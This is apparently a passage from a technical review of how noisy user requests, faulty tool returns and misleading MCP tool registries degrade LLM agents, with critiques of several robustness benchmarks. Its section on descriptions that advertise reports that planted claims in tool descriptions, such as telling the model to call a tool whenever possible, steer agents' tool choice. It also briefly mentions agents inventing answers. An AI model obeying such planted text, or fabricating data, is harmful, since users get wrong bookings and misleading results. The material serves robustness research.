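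More than half of the failed runs contained several kinds of faulty arguments, and most kinds tended to appear with values that didn't fit the task. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as faults being passed on. But faults in the same run may also share a cause, such as an unclear request, so the pattern doesn't show how much damage one bad value does.

Gurram measured how altering one tool-call argument affects final answers, using 1,085 pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task twice. In one run of each pair, after the model had written its first tool call, software replaced an argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

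When every call in the altered run executed without an error, the increase was 44.7 points. This fits the idea that silent defects are worse, but it isn't a fair causal comparison because the runs were selected by what happened after the alteration. The experiment also used simulated tools and older models. The prompt omitted the tools' parameter schemas, which probably contributed to the high error rate even when arguments weren't altered.

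The scoring method almost hid the effect. A panel of three language models judged the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a stored reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task but doesn't give the correct temperature. A team that scores its booking agent this way could easily miss a wrong fare.

In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that, under their assumptions, total distortion grows in proportion to the number of calls $T$, and deviations from that trend are at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability. They conclude that re-grounding the agent in the facts about every nine steps is enough to control the error. This could suit long research tasks, in which many small inaccuracies add up. It suits the Vienna trip less well, because the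 booking takes only four calls and one wrong fare at the start is enough to exceed the budget.

Agents could also keep track of what they haven't confirmed. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent can store a result based on weak evidence and later use it to justify other decisions. If the agent saved the fare as "212 euros, from search, not confirmed", the warning would still be there when it calculated the hotel budget.

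### What a model can repair

Wang and colleagues argue that tool noise does more harm than user noise because a model can use general knowledge to repair an unclear request but not to replace a missing or wrong tool return. They don't test this explanation, but one of their measurements is consistent with it. User noise made the models most uncertain at the first step, while tool noise kept their uncertainty relatively high from the middle of the task to the end. One would expect this if models can resolve an unclear request early on but can't resolve a defective return. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement shows only a correlation.

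Other results suggest that the harm noise does isn't determined by whether it comes from users or tools. Contradictory instructions did more harm than any other user noise in their tests, and an agent can't use general knowledge to work out which of two dates a traveller means. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite order, with user noise doing more harm than tool noise. When they removed a detail from the user's request, GPT-4o-mini's arguments deviated from the task in about half of the runs, compared with 14 to 20% when they altered tool returns. Most of the altered returns still contained every fact under a different name, whereas the request was missing one.

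The argument works better as a distinction between errors of form and missing facts. A model can often use what it already knows to correct a misspelt city, a renamed field or a missing bracket. It can't work out a traveller's preferred date or tonight's fare that way, whether the information is missing from the user's request or the tool's result.

A defective result doesn't always mean that the evidence is lost. In Gurram's experiment, the software altered only the first call, so an agent that noticed the wrong city could have asked again. The notes in ToolBench-X helped because the correct answer was still available. In both cases, many agents failed to look for evidence they could have obtained. But Tian and colleagues built a recovery path into every task, so we can't tell from their results how often one exists in real use.

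A model that can make sense of garbled text can just as fluently fill in data it should not guess, such as the last digit of a truncated price. Wang and colleagues observed that reasoning models often mistook noise for an important signal and built a logical but false explanation around it.

When the airline's search is the only source of fares, the agent can't verify the 212 euros by searching again. But if the agent sets a maximum price in the booking call, a real fare above that limit causes an error before the traveller pays, instead of going unnoticed.

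## Unclear users and misleading tool lists

The booking agent reads the traveller's message and the tool registry before it makes its first call. A fault in either text can lead it to make a valid call that doesn't do what the traveller wanted. Because the tool works correctly, its output may show no sign of the mistake.

### How an unclear message becomes a wrong call

Suppose the traveller writes, "I need a hotel on 09/03." In Lisbon this means 9 March, but an American would read it as 3 September. The `search_hotels` tool requires a single date, so the agent has to choose one or ask. If it chooses September, it gets real rooms and prices, and every later step uses the wrong month without triggering an error.

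When a user's messages contradict each other, the agent has two clear instructions and can't follow both. The traveller first sets a budget of 600 euros for the whole trip, then later writes, "Up to 300 a night is fine for the hotel." Two nights at that price would use the whole budget and leave nothing for the flight. An agent that follows only the latest message may spend 812 euros, including the 212-euro fare. She may have increased her budget or forgotten it, and the agent can't find out which by using its tools.

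Irrelevant detail can lead an agent to assume a condition the user never set. If a user writes, "My sister and I loved the Hilton in Budapest. Anyway, two nights in Vienna, please," the agent may search only for Hiltons and miss cheaper hotels. A remark about the weather is probably less risky, since the experiments in *Lost in the Noise* suggest that extra text does more harm the more closely it resembles the question.

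A shift of topic makes it harder to tell what a short reply refers to. Suppose an agent finds a hotel room for a traveller, who then asks about Austrian plug sockets and the price of a museum ticket. When she writes, "Good, book it," the agent may buy the ticket instead of booking the room. The agent can reduce this risk by naming the hotel and its price before it books.

The risk with boundary probing is that the agent will invent an answer. Suppose a user asks in January which gate her March flight will leave from. The airline hasn't assigned one yet, so the agent should say so, but it may instead make up a gate or keep searching.

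Typos do little harm when the surrounding words show what the user meant. A model can read "Viena" as Vienna, but it can't correct a wrong character in a booking code. Zhou and colleagues used a model to generate typos and told it to leave numbers, dates and proper nouns alone, so the small effect they measured mostly concerns typos that are easy to correct. At least one example still contained misspelled names, with a patient called "Jonh" and a doctor called "Smmith". They also cite a bug report about LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, in which a user's misspelling ended up in the name of a nonexistent tool and crashed the program.

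### Reworded requests and strict scoring

A paraphrase changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning, so it should lead to the same call. "Find me the cheapest flight to Vienna" and "What's the lowest fare to VIE?" both call for `search_flights`, though the agent may copy "Vienna" into a field that accepts only airport codes. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested nine models on 200 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls. A language model reworded each request, and one of the researchers checked 50 of the reworded requests and found no change in meaning.

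The scores of the five models they ran themselves fell by 13 to 19% of their original value, and those of the four commercial models by 8 to 17%. Much of this loss seems to come from the scoring. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the scorer accepted the locations "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The reworded request used "Miami,FL". The models then entered "Miami, FL", which the scorer marked wrong.

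Mismatched parameter values made up 70 to 90% of the errors. Llama3.1-70B's score fell 14 percentage points, from 96.5 to 82.5%. If the same range applies to that loss, other errors account for only about 1.4 to 4.2 points of it. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning instead of by exact text. This would be fairer, but it could hide real failures. For example, a weather tool that takes free text will probably accept "Miami, FL", but one with a fixed list of places may reject it.

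Wording can also affect which tool a model chooses. In another LlamaIndex bug report cited by Zhou and colleagues, a request to "summarise the document" went to a search tool instead of the intended `list_doc`. The remedy was to edit the tools' descriptions, so the user's wording was only part of the problem.

### When to ask the user

An agent doesn't need to ask about something it can look up, such as the traveller's home airport in her profile. For the rest, the decision depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and how much a wrong guess would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the guess is right, $L$ the loss if the agent acts on a wrong guess, $c$ the cost of interrupting the user, and $q$ the probability that her reply settles the matter. Guessing costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Asking costs $c$, plus the same expected loss whenever the reply doesn't help. Asking is therefore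 better when

$$q(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that "09/03" means 9 March. Searching for the wrong date does little harm, so the agent should search and mention the date it used. But if it is about to book a non-refundable room for 380 euros, asking a question with a 90% chance of a useful reply prevents an expected loss of about 34 euros, which is worth a few seconds of the user's time. The best time to ask is often after the search and just before the payment.

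But the agent rarely knows $p$, and common tests give models little reason to estimate it. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) argue in *The "I Don't Know" Filter* that the usual metrics encourage models to commit to an answer even when uncertain. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's test is an example, because it compares the model's call with a stored one, and a clarifying question contains no call to compare.

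Broecker and colleagues propose a metric that counts the harm from wrong calls. They also propose a small trainable filter that estimates the model's uncertainty and blocks doubtful calls, leaving the model itself unchanged. But the filter doesn't ask for the missing information, so the traveller would still have no room. Software could turn a blocked call into a question about the doubtful argument.

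### What the model knows about a tool

Even a perfectly clear request can fail if the registry is misleading. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, represent a tool $t_i$ as a name, a description, an input schema and an implementation. The model never sees the implementation. For a request $q$, it picks

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t_i} P(t_i \mid q, \text{name}_i, \text{desc}_i, \text{schema}_i)$$

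or no tool at all. Vague text can make it overlook the right tool, and text that is too general can make it choose the wrong one.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor doubt that tests with badly named tools reveal much about real use, because developers usually control their own tools' names and descriptions. This objection is reasonable for a company that writes all its own tools, but weaker for an agent that connects to other people's MCP servers. Of the 10,831 servers in *From Docs to Descriptions*, 3,449 (32%) had wrong parameter meanings and 3,093 (29%) lacked descriptions of what their tools return. Anyone can publish an MCP server, so servers from carefully chosen suppliers should have fewer of these faults.

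### Two tools with one name

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 servers from two public directories and found name collisions between 775 tools. The most common shared name was `search`, which 32 servers used. MCP had no formal system for keeping such names apart, so the effect of a collision depended on the software that connected the servers to the model.

Some software rejects a tool list that contains duplicates, while other software fails less obviously. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference*, a companion piece, reports that model providers' APIs refuse requests with duplicate names. Zhou and colleagues based their duplicate-name tests on a bug report in which OpenAI's agent software froze. Microsoft says that this software raises an error instead, so the behaviour may depend on the version.

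The software can also send the call to the wrong server. *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, a post on the forum of the coding assistant Cursor, describes a user who had connected GitHub and the project-tracking service Linear, which both offered a tool called `list_issues`. Cursor had added prefixes, so the model could call `mcp_linear_list_issues`, but the call went to whichever server came first in the list. With GitHub first, Linear calls failed because GitHub's tool required an `owner`. When the user reversed the order, GitHub calls went to Linear. This is a single report, but the reversal is good evidence that list order was the cause. Prefixes are a common fix for name conflicts, but they work only if the software also uses them to route the call.

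These cases also limit what AgentRobustBench's five duplicate-name types can show. Those types test whether a model can choose between two tools with the same name, but the model makes no choice if the provider rejects the tool list or the software hangs.

### Lists of similar tools

Tools can have different names and still be easy to confuse. Microsoft found `websearch`, `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search` among the tools in its survey. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report about an MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. Nine related tools had vague descriptions, and the model picked the wrong one. The fix was to add notes on when not to use each tool.

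To measure the effect of similar tools, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to the list for each BFCL request, which raised the average list length from 2.7 tools to 5.6. Scores fell by 1 to 8%. Qwen2.5-72B solved two fewer of the 200 tasks, which could be chance, and Granite3.1-8B solved 15 fewer. AgentRobustBench quotes their figure of 13 to 19% for reworded requests and changed tool lists together, but it applies only to the rewording.

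In some of these errors, the agent chose the wrong tool. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, for example, one agent called a tool that returned the whole league table instead of one that would have returned the club's position. In other errors, the agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong arguments, so a longer list of tools can cause mistakes even when the agent picks the right one.

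The lists in this experiment represent the tools that a search component has selected as most relevant. An agent without a search component may see far more tools. Most servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and recommended fewer than 20.

### Misspelt, meaningless and false names

An early study shows that a false name can be worse than a meaningless one. In *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 105 user requests and 568 tools to build five environments with increasing noise in the names of tools and parameters. The tool descriptions still explained what each tool did. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two models and a group of people chose the right tool.

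| Environment | What changed | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 75.2 | 80.0 | 88.6 |
| Slight | Extra, missing or wrong characters in half of the tool or parameter names | 59.1 | 77.1 | 88.6 |
| Medium | Half of the tool or parameter names reversed or replaced with random strings | 69.5 | 84.3 | 88.6 |
| Heavy | Tool names swapped with each other, or parameter names swapped and new required parameters added | 56.2 | 60.0 | 85.7 |
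| Union | One change to tool names and one to parameters, drawn from the levels above | 53.3 | 58.1 | 85.7 |

Random names did not measurably lower GPT-4's score, and the model could still read the tool descriptions. It scored higher in the medium environment, but the difference could be chance. In the heavy environment, each swapped name pointed to the wrong tool, and GPT-4's score fell by 20 points. Only half of the heavy cases had swapped tool names. The other half had changed parameters, which had little influence on the choice of tool. If GPT-4 scored about 80% on the parameter half, it must have scored only about 40% on the half with swapped names.

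GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with slightly misspelt tool names than with random ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct noise. If a tool is listed as `serch_hotels` and the model corrects the name to `search_hotels`, it calls a tool that doesn't exist. This doesn't happen with a random string because there is no misspelling to correct.

Both models are old, and real registries rarely contain shuffled names, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Uninformative and abbreviated names are more realistic. With a tool called `srch_h2`, the agent has to rely on the description, which is often enough if it is accurate. If the registry also contains a tool with a more familiar name, such as `search_hotels`, the model may choose that tool without carefully comparing the descriptions.

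### Descriptions that advertise

A tool's description can change a model's choice without giving useful information about the tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and took the same arguments, then added a sentence or an example to one description. The table shows the percentage of 516 test cases in which each model correctly called the edited tool and the percentage in which it correctly called the original, though a model could call both in the same case.

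| Added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is the most effective one, and the model should call it whenever possible | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
| The tool is actively maintained | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| An example of use | 47.3 / 41.9 | 46.7 / 29.3 |
| Google developed the tool | 66.7 / 46.5 | 37.4 / 37.6 |
| Over 10 million people trust it | 57.4 / 45.2 | 37.6 / 38.4 |

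With several edits combined, both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. The order of the tools also affected the results. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. Faghih and colleagues therefore tested every pair in both orders. In a deployed agent, a server update that only reorders the list could change which tool the agent uses.

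The tools in each pair were equivalent, so any small difference could decide the model's choice. Choosing the advertised tool did no harm, and the share of correctly handled requests stayed at about 75 to 81%. The large ratios therefore don't show that a boast would draw a model away from a better tool.

The type of edit also matters. Across ten models, rewriting a description in a professional tone had almost no effect, with usage rates of 46.6% for the edited tool and 44.0% for the original. AgentRobustBench cites the tenfold difference as evidence that paraphrasing a description changes tool choice, but that difference came from added claims. The weak effect of tone fits better with Zhou and colleagues' own finding that paraphrasing reduces accuracy only slightly.

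Sensitivity to wording can also be useful. *From Docs to Descriptions* compared servers that did the same job and found that the one whose descriptions met the paper's quality standard had a 72% chance of being selected, against 20% for a random choice. A model should favour clear and accurate descriptions, but it can't check whether they are true.

Claims about speed and price are a particular risk because users often ask for a fast or cheap option. If the traveller asks to keep costs down, the agent may prefer a tool called `book_hotel_Budget` even if that tool adds a 20-euro fee. Misleading text of this kind was among the most harmful noise in AgentRobustBench. Its frequency in practice is less clear, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that none of the bug reports they found exactly matches their response-time labels. A booking agent can avoid relying on price claims by getting a full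 price from each tool before it pays.

### Descriptions that no longer match the tool

One of the bug reports behind AgentRobustBench concerns the customer-service test TauBench. The description of its tool for finding one-stop flights, `search_onestop_flight`, referred to direct flights, so a traveller who asks for a direct flight could get a list of connections. A careful model could notice that the tool's name contradicts its description. There may be no such clue in another report, about a server for the network inventory system NetBox. A misleading description of a filter led to searches that returned every record instead of the selected ones, without an error.

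A tool's description can also become wrong while the agent is working. A report about Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, describes how an MCP server can replace its tools mid-session without the framework checking the change. Microsoft notes that servers can change their tool lists at any time, but only 226 of the 1,470 it surveyed declared that they might.

The operator can detect changes to the text of the tool list by saving a copy and comparing it with a fresh one before each session and whenever the server reports an update. To detect changes in a tool's code that leave its description the same, the operator can run a few read-only calls with known answers, such as a search for direct flights on a route where all flights have a stop. If the tool returns any flights, either its description or its data is wrong.

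## Measuring how much each kind of noise costs

AgentNoiseBench, AgentRobustBench and ToolBench-X all measure the effect of a fault as the difference between an agent's results with it and without it. They use different tasks, amounts of noise and definitions of success, so a 30-point loss in one is not equivalent to the same loss in another.

### The same task, clean and noisy

Suppose the booking team wants to know how much an outdated fare hurts the agent's performance. It takes a task that the agent can solve, such as the Vienna trip, and makes `search_flights` return 212 euros for the 260-euro flight. `book_flight` still quotes the real fare before it charges the card, so an agent that reads the quote can correct its budget. Everything else stays the same, including the model, its instructions and the limit on steps.

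The team should also run the recovery path, because a path that looks valid in the design may not work. Tian and colleagues did this automatically for 1,250 candidate tasks, and 1,142 passed. In the other 108 (about 9%), either the clean version or the recovery path failed to produce the stored answer. Without the check, some of these tasks would have counted as agent failures.

Running each task in both versions gives more information than two averages. The table shows invented results for 100 tasks.

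| | Solved with noise | Failed with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Solved clean | 55 | 25 |
| Failed clean | 5 | 15 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 60% because 25 tasks switch from success to failure and 5 switch the other way. Some of these switches are due to chance, since a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time with identical tools. A second clean run shows how many switches to expect by chance. If 5 tasks switch in each direction between the two clean runs, the noise probably accounts for about 20 of the 25 new failures.

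The three benchmarks apply this method in different ways.

| | AgentNoiseBench | AgentRobustBench | ToolBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A quarter of the tasks in each conversational scenario, plus 500 search questions | 199 single-turn requests | 1,106 tasks that need several tools |
| Models | 24 | 21 | 12 |
| Source of the noise | A language model with a prompt tuned to do damage | Fixed rules, fixed error messages and model-written text | Faulty versions of the tools |
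| Clean comparison | The same tasks, for every model | All 199 requests, although some noise types cover fewer | 200 tasks and five models |
| Success | The right outcome, with a stricter version that also requires valid steps | The right tool call | The right final state or answer |

### AgentNoiseBench: noise tuned against a strong agent

Wang and colleagues added noise to four existing tests. Two of them, τ²-bench (a successor to TauBench) and VitaBench (which includes deliveries and in-store services), simulate conversations with customers. The other two are sets of questions that require several searches. They added only tool noise to these because they have no user. Each model attempted each task four times.

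A language model wrote the noise. It received a user message or tool return $x$ together with a prompt $\theta$, and produced an altered version $\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)$. The researchers left this model unchanged and searched only for the most damaging prompt:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

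Here $A_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference agent (OpenAI's o3 in the paper), and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ measures how much the noise lowers its performance. The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}$ is 1 if the task still has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. Without this constraint, the most damaging noise for the Vienna trip would be a message that no flights exist. The search for noise may instead produce a false note about a strike, for example, as long as the flight can still be booked.

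After the search, Wang and colleagues used the same fixed prompt for every model, so no model faced a prompt written to exploit its weaknesses. The noise could still differ between models, because the agents ask different questions and call different tools, which gives the noise writer different text to alter.

Tests with tuned noise approximate unusually bad conditions, so the losses are probably larger than the same types of noise would cause at their natural strength. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered o3's score by 13 points, the smallest drop of any model, although one might expect the noise to harm o3 most. This result is consistent with the researchers' assumption that noise strong enough to disrupt a capable agent will also disrupt weaker ones.

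For the stricter measure of success, the final outcome must be right and every step on the way must be valid:

$$\text{SGA}(\tau;\mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{I}_{\text{task}}(s_T;\mathcal{T}) \prod_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}_{\text{step}}(s_i,\mathcal{T})$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the task's requirements and both indicators are 0 or 1. The rule excludes agents that reach the right answer by luck, but it may also exclude good recoveries. If the booking agent subtracts 212 euros, then notices the real fare and corrects the budget, one of its steps was wrong and the run can fail. Long tasks also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, a flawless run of 30 steps passes only 74% of the time. The paper names average task success over four attempts as its main measure, which leaves unclear whether the main results apply the stricter rule.

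Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Execution failures were the most harmful type of tool noise, with an average score of 0.31. But the most harmful type varied between settings, as seen in GPT-5.2's scores.

| Setting | Clean | Execution failure | Incomplete | Wrong facts | Misleading | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| Delivery | 62.1 | 28.7 | 56.3 | 48.6 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
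| In-store | 65.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 |
| Retail | 73.2 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 66.7 |

On the in-store tasks, incomplete results did more harm than execution failures for 13 of 16 models, although Wang and colleagues describe incomplete results as relatively mild. GPT-4.1's score fell from 59 to 13 with incomplete results and to 41 with execution failures. On the retail tasks, every model scored lower with ambiguous instructions than with contradictory ones, although they identify contradictory instructions as the most harmful kind of user noise.

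Some of this variation may come from small samples. The airline scores under user noise are all multiples of 1/48, which fits twelve tasks with four attempts each. If one task goes from always succeeding to always failing, the score drops by more than 8 points. The paper's margins of about 2 points reflect variation between runs and don't account for the choice of tasks.

Some noise may also have had no effect, or some numbers may be wrong. On the in-store tasks, all 16 models scored exactly the same with redundant tool output as they did without noise. In one of the two search tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-3.5-turbo have identical scores in all six columns. GPT-3.5-turbo's clean score of 0.44 there is also hard to reconcile with its 0.18 on the other search test and the paper's reported average of 0.17 for the two. The broad finding that noise lowers scores doesn't depend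 on these numbers, but a ranking of individual noise types might.

### Points lost and share lost

An agent that starts with a higher score can lose more points, so whether it looks fragile depends on how one expresses the loss. The table uses the tool-noise results from τ²-bench, converted to percentages.

| Model | Clean | With tool noise | Points lost | Share of clean score lost | Failures, compared with clean |
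|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 20 | 25% | 2.1 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 26 | 46% | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87 | 56 | 31 | 36% | 3.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 47 | 31 | 16 | 34% | 1.3 times |
| o3 | 70 | 57 | 13 | 19% | 1.4 times |

With noise, GPT-5.2 lost 20 of its 81 points, about a quarter, while GPT-4.1 lost 26 of its 56, nearly half. Qwen3-Max lost the most points of any model, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3-0324, but the two lost about the same share of their scores. Even with noise, Qwen3-Max scored as high as GPT-4.1 did without it.

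The score with noise is the most useful number for a team choosing a model, because customers will use the model in noisy conditions. Points lost are better for planning, because a 20-point loss means 200 more failures in every 1,000 tasks. The share lost is better for comparing how easily noise disrupts a model's successes. The growth in failures can mislead on its own, as with Qwen3-Max, whose failures more than tripled because it had so few to begin with.

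The average drop of 20.8% must be a relative decline, not a drop in percentage points. Wang and colleagues report an average decline of 24.1% on VitaBench, where the models lost only about 10 points to tool noise and 8 to user noise.

### Does tool noise harm agents more than user noise?

Wang and colleagues conclude that it does, across model families and settings. Their explanation is that a model can repair an unclear request but not a missing fact. The table averages all 25 rows of their main results, which include several models both with and without explicit reasoning.

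| Test | Clean score | Loss to tool noise | Loss to user noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64 | 22 points (35%) | 7 points (11%) |
| VitaBench | 41 | 10 points (24%) | 8 points (19%) |

The claim that user noise does less harm holds for every model on τ²-bench, but on VitaBench the average difference is less than 2 points. The two VitaBench scores are equal in six of the 25 rows, including those for GPT-5.2 (0.45) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning (0.41), and user noise did more harm in another five. In 15 rows the scores are within 2 points of each other, a gap hardly larger than the variation between runs.

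Missing evidence is probably not the whole explanation, because the difference did not carry over to VitaBench. The paper's introduction suggests another cause, that the simulated user is variable and hard to control. A simulated traveller told to be vague may answer the agent's first question so clearly that the vagueness disappears, whereas a tool error appears exactly as the researchers intended. Tool noise may therefore reduce performance more partly because more of the intended noise reaches the agent.

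The detailed results make the comparison harder still, because the tables for user noise and tool noise give different clean scores for the same model. On the delivery tasks, o3's clean score is 39.0 in the user-noise table and 53.7 in the tool-noise table. None of the five kinds of user noise lowered o3's score relative to 39.0, and it scored 7 to 17 points higher with four of them, but three of the five lowered its score relative to 53.7. Qwen3-Max without reasoning has clean scores of 27.0 and 47.5 in the same two tables.

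In the airline results, the score with ambiguous requests matches the score with misleading tool results to the decimal for 15 of 16 models. The scores for redundant user messages and redundant tool output also match for 15 of the 16. Separate experiments would almost never agree so often, so some of these columns are probably copies. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that tool noise did more harm than user noise on τ²-bench and roughly the same harm on VitaBench.

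### AgentRobustBench: one forced fault in every task

Zhou and colleagues took 199 requests with known correct tool calls from five existing tests. API-Bank supplied 74 of them, ToolEyes 51, BFCL 32, and RoTBench and ToolAlpaca 21 each. Adding the 22 noise types wherever they fitted produced 3,522 noisy versions. A program with fixed rules scored the calls, so no language model had to judge them. The loss for a component $X$ of the decision process is

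$$\Delta_X = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{average accuracy with noise of type } X$$

| Component | Typical loss | Range across 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Under 5 points | Losses of 1 to 5 |
| Action | 10 to 20 points | From a gain of 1 to a loss of 20 |
| Reward | About 40 points | Losses of 32 to 51 |
| Transition | About 30 points | Losses of 17 to 58 |

The small loss for observation combines noise that lowers accuracy with noise that has almost no effect. Typos lowered accuracy for all 21 models, by almost 8 points on average, while rewording the tools' descriptions lowered it by less than half a point. The margin of error on a single model's loss is about 9 points, so most of the individual typo results could be due to chance. The typo effect is credible because the models agree, although all of them saw the same misspelt requests.

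The 40-point loss from reward noise probably overstates the harm of misleading labels. In two of the six reward types, the correct tool's name is an abbreviation, and the stored answer changes along with the name. These two types caused the largest losses. Three tool-trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters lost 33 to 43 points across all six types, but 23 to 31 without the two abbreviation types. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 33 points overall, but only 10 from a misleading description and 14 from a response-time label.

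For action and reward noise, the clean and noisy scores also come from different sets of tasks. The ToolEyes requests count towards the clean score but have no versions with these types of noise. If they are easier or harder than the rest, that affects the difference between the scores. This could explain why MUA-RL-32B, one of the largest models, appears to gain slightly from action noise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the duplicate tools helped it to tell the options apart, which is also possible. Comparing each noisy request with its own clean version would show which explanation is right.

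For transition noise, the test scored what the model did after its first tool call returned an error. Because the error came at the same point in every task, the six kinds of error can be compared. But the test left out errors midway through a task, which Wang and colleagues found the most harmful for most models.

A simple program that repeated the model's first call unchanged would have avoided the entire 30-point loss, because scoring depends only on the call after the error. The loss therefore measures the effect of leaving the retry to the model.

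The requests are also single-turn, so the agent has only one chance to get each one right. A deployed agent could ask the traveller which of two tools she prefers, or return to the problem later. But a wrong call in deployment can also disrupt later steps, which can't happen in this test. The measured losses may therefore be too high for some faults and too low for others.

Language models wrote much of the noise, which limits how natural it is. Zhou and colleagues had to use the older GPT-4o-mini to generate typos because stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse to add them. They then used GPT-5.4 to compare 196 pairs of original and altered texts, and it found no shift in intent in any of them. This is reasonable evidence that the requests kept their meaning, but it doesn't show that people make the same typos as GPT-4o-mini.

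### ToolBench-X: faults that call for a diagnosis

In ToolBench-X, agents work on tasks that typically need four tools, some of which are faulty. The best of the twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, completed 51.3% of the 1,106 tasks. GPT-5.4 was second with 45.3%, and Kimi-K2.6 came last with 21.2%. An answer counts as correct if the final state matches the stored one or the agent's reply contains the stored answer, so a reply that mentioned both 212 and 260 euros could pass. However, when Tian and colleagues compared the scoring with human judgement on 100 tasks, the two agreed on 97.

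Average accuracy ranged from 26% for invocation errors, where the call changes on its way to the tool, to 58% for output drift, where the right value arrives in an unexpected form. Each task has only the fault that suits it, so the tasks with invocation errors may have been harder even without the fault. Checking this would require clean scores, measured without faults, for each type of fault. Tian and colleagues measured clean scores for only five models on a sample of 200 tasks, and they don't report them by type of fault. Their results therefore show which combinations of task and fault are hardest for agents, but not how much each fault lowers accuracy.

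On the sample of 200 tasks, giving the five models a note about the fault after a failed attempt raised their accuracy by 24 to 32 percentage points more than giving them ten extra rounds without a note. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 77.5% with notes and 53.5% with extra rounds.

Both methods gave another chance only to agents that had failed, so neither could turn a success into a failure. Extra rounds would have raised the scores somewhat even if the models had just guessed again. The gain from these rounds is therefore a generous estimate of what more computation would achieve in deployment, where an agent might also abandon a correct answer. This strengthens the case that the models failed more for lack of a diagnosis than for lack of time.

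The models' behaviour after an error also supports this. After the first failed call, they called the same tool again in 44 to 76% of cases and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Frequent retrying didn't distinguish good models from bad ones, since both Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and the much weaker GPT-4o did it. Retrying works for a timeout but doesn't help when a field has been renamed.

Tian and colleagues also divided the number of calls each agent made by the number of tools the task specified. This ratio averaged 0.77 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and 0.95 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o solved far fewer tasks. Across the twelve models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.33, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

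Among failed attempts in ToolBench-X, 48.6% involved many further calls that didn't solve the problem, and 26.7% ended early or with an invalid answer. In AgentRobustBench, nearly half of one model's failures after an error contained no tool call. That model has only 3 billion parameters and got a single chance to respond. The agents in ToolBench-X are mostly much stronger and can keep going, so they typically fail by persisting with the wrong remedy.

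### Do larger models and explicit reasoning help?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably lose fewer points to noise. LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, lost 30 points to transition noise with 8 billion parameters and 40 with 32 billion. The larger version scored higher with clean tools (78% against 71%) but slightly lower after an error (38% against 42%). The Qwen3 models lost 29 points at 8 billion parameters, 25 at 14 billion and 38 at 32 billion.

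According to the paper, MUA-RL is the only family in which the largest model loses the fewest points, but the paper's table shows smaller losses for the 14-billion-parameter version. That version lost 33 points to reward noise and 20 to transition noise, compared with 40 and 22 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The margins of error are about 7 points, so the safest reading is that size made no consistent difference.

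Larger models can still be the better choice. Averaged over all the noisy tasks, accuracy rose with model size from 48 to 51% for LoopTool and from 45 to 52% for Qwen3. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy remained because clean accuracy rose too. The open models in this comparison have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens in much larger ones.

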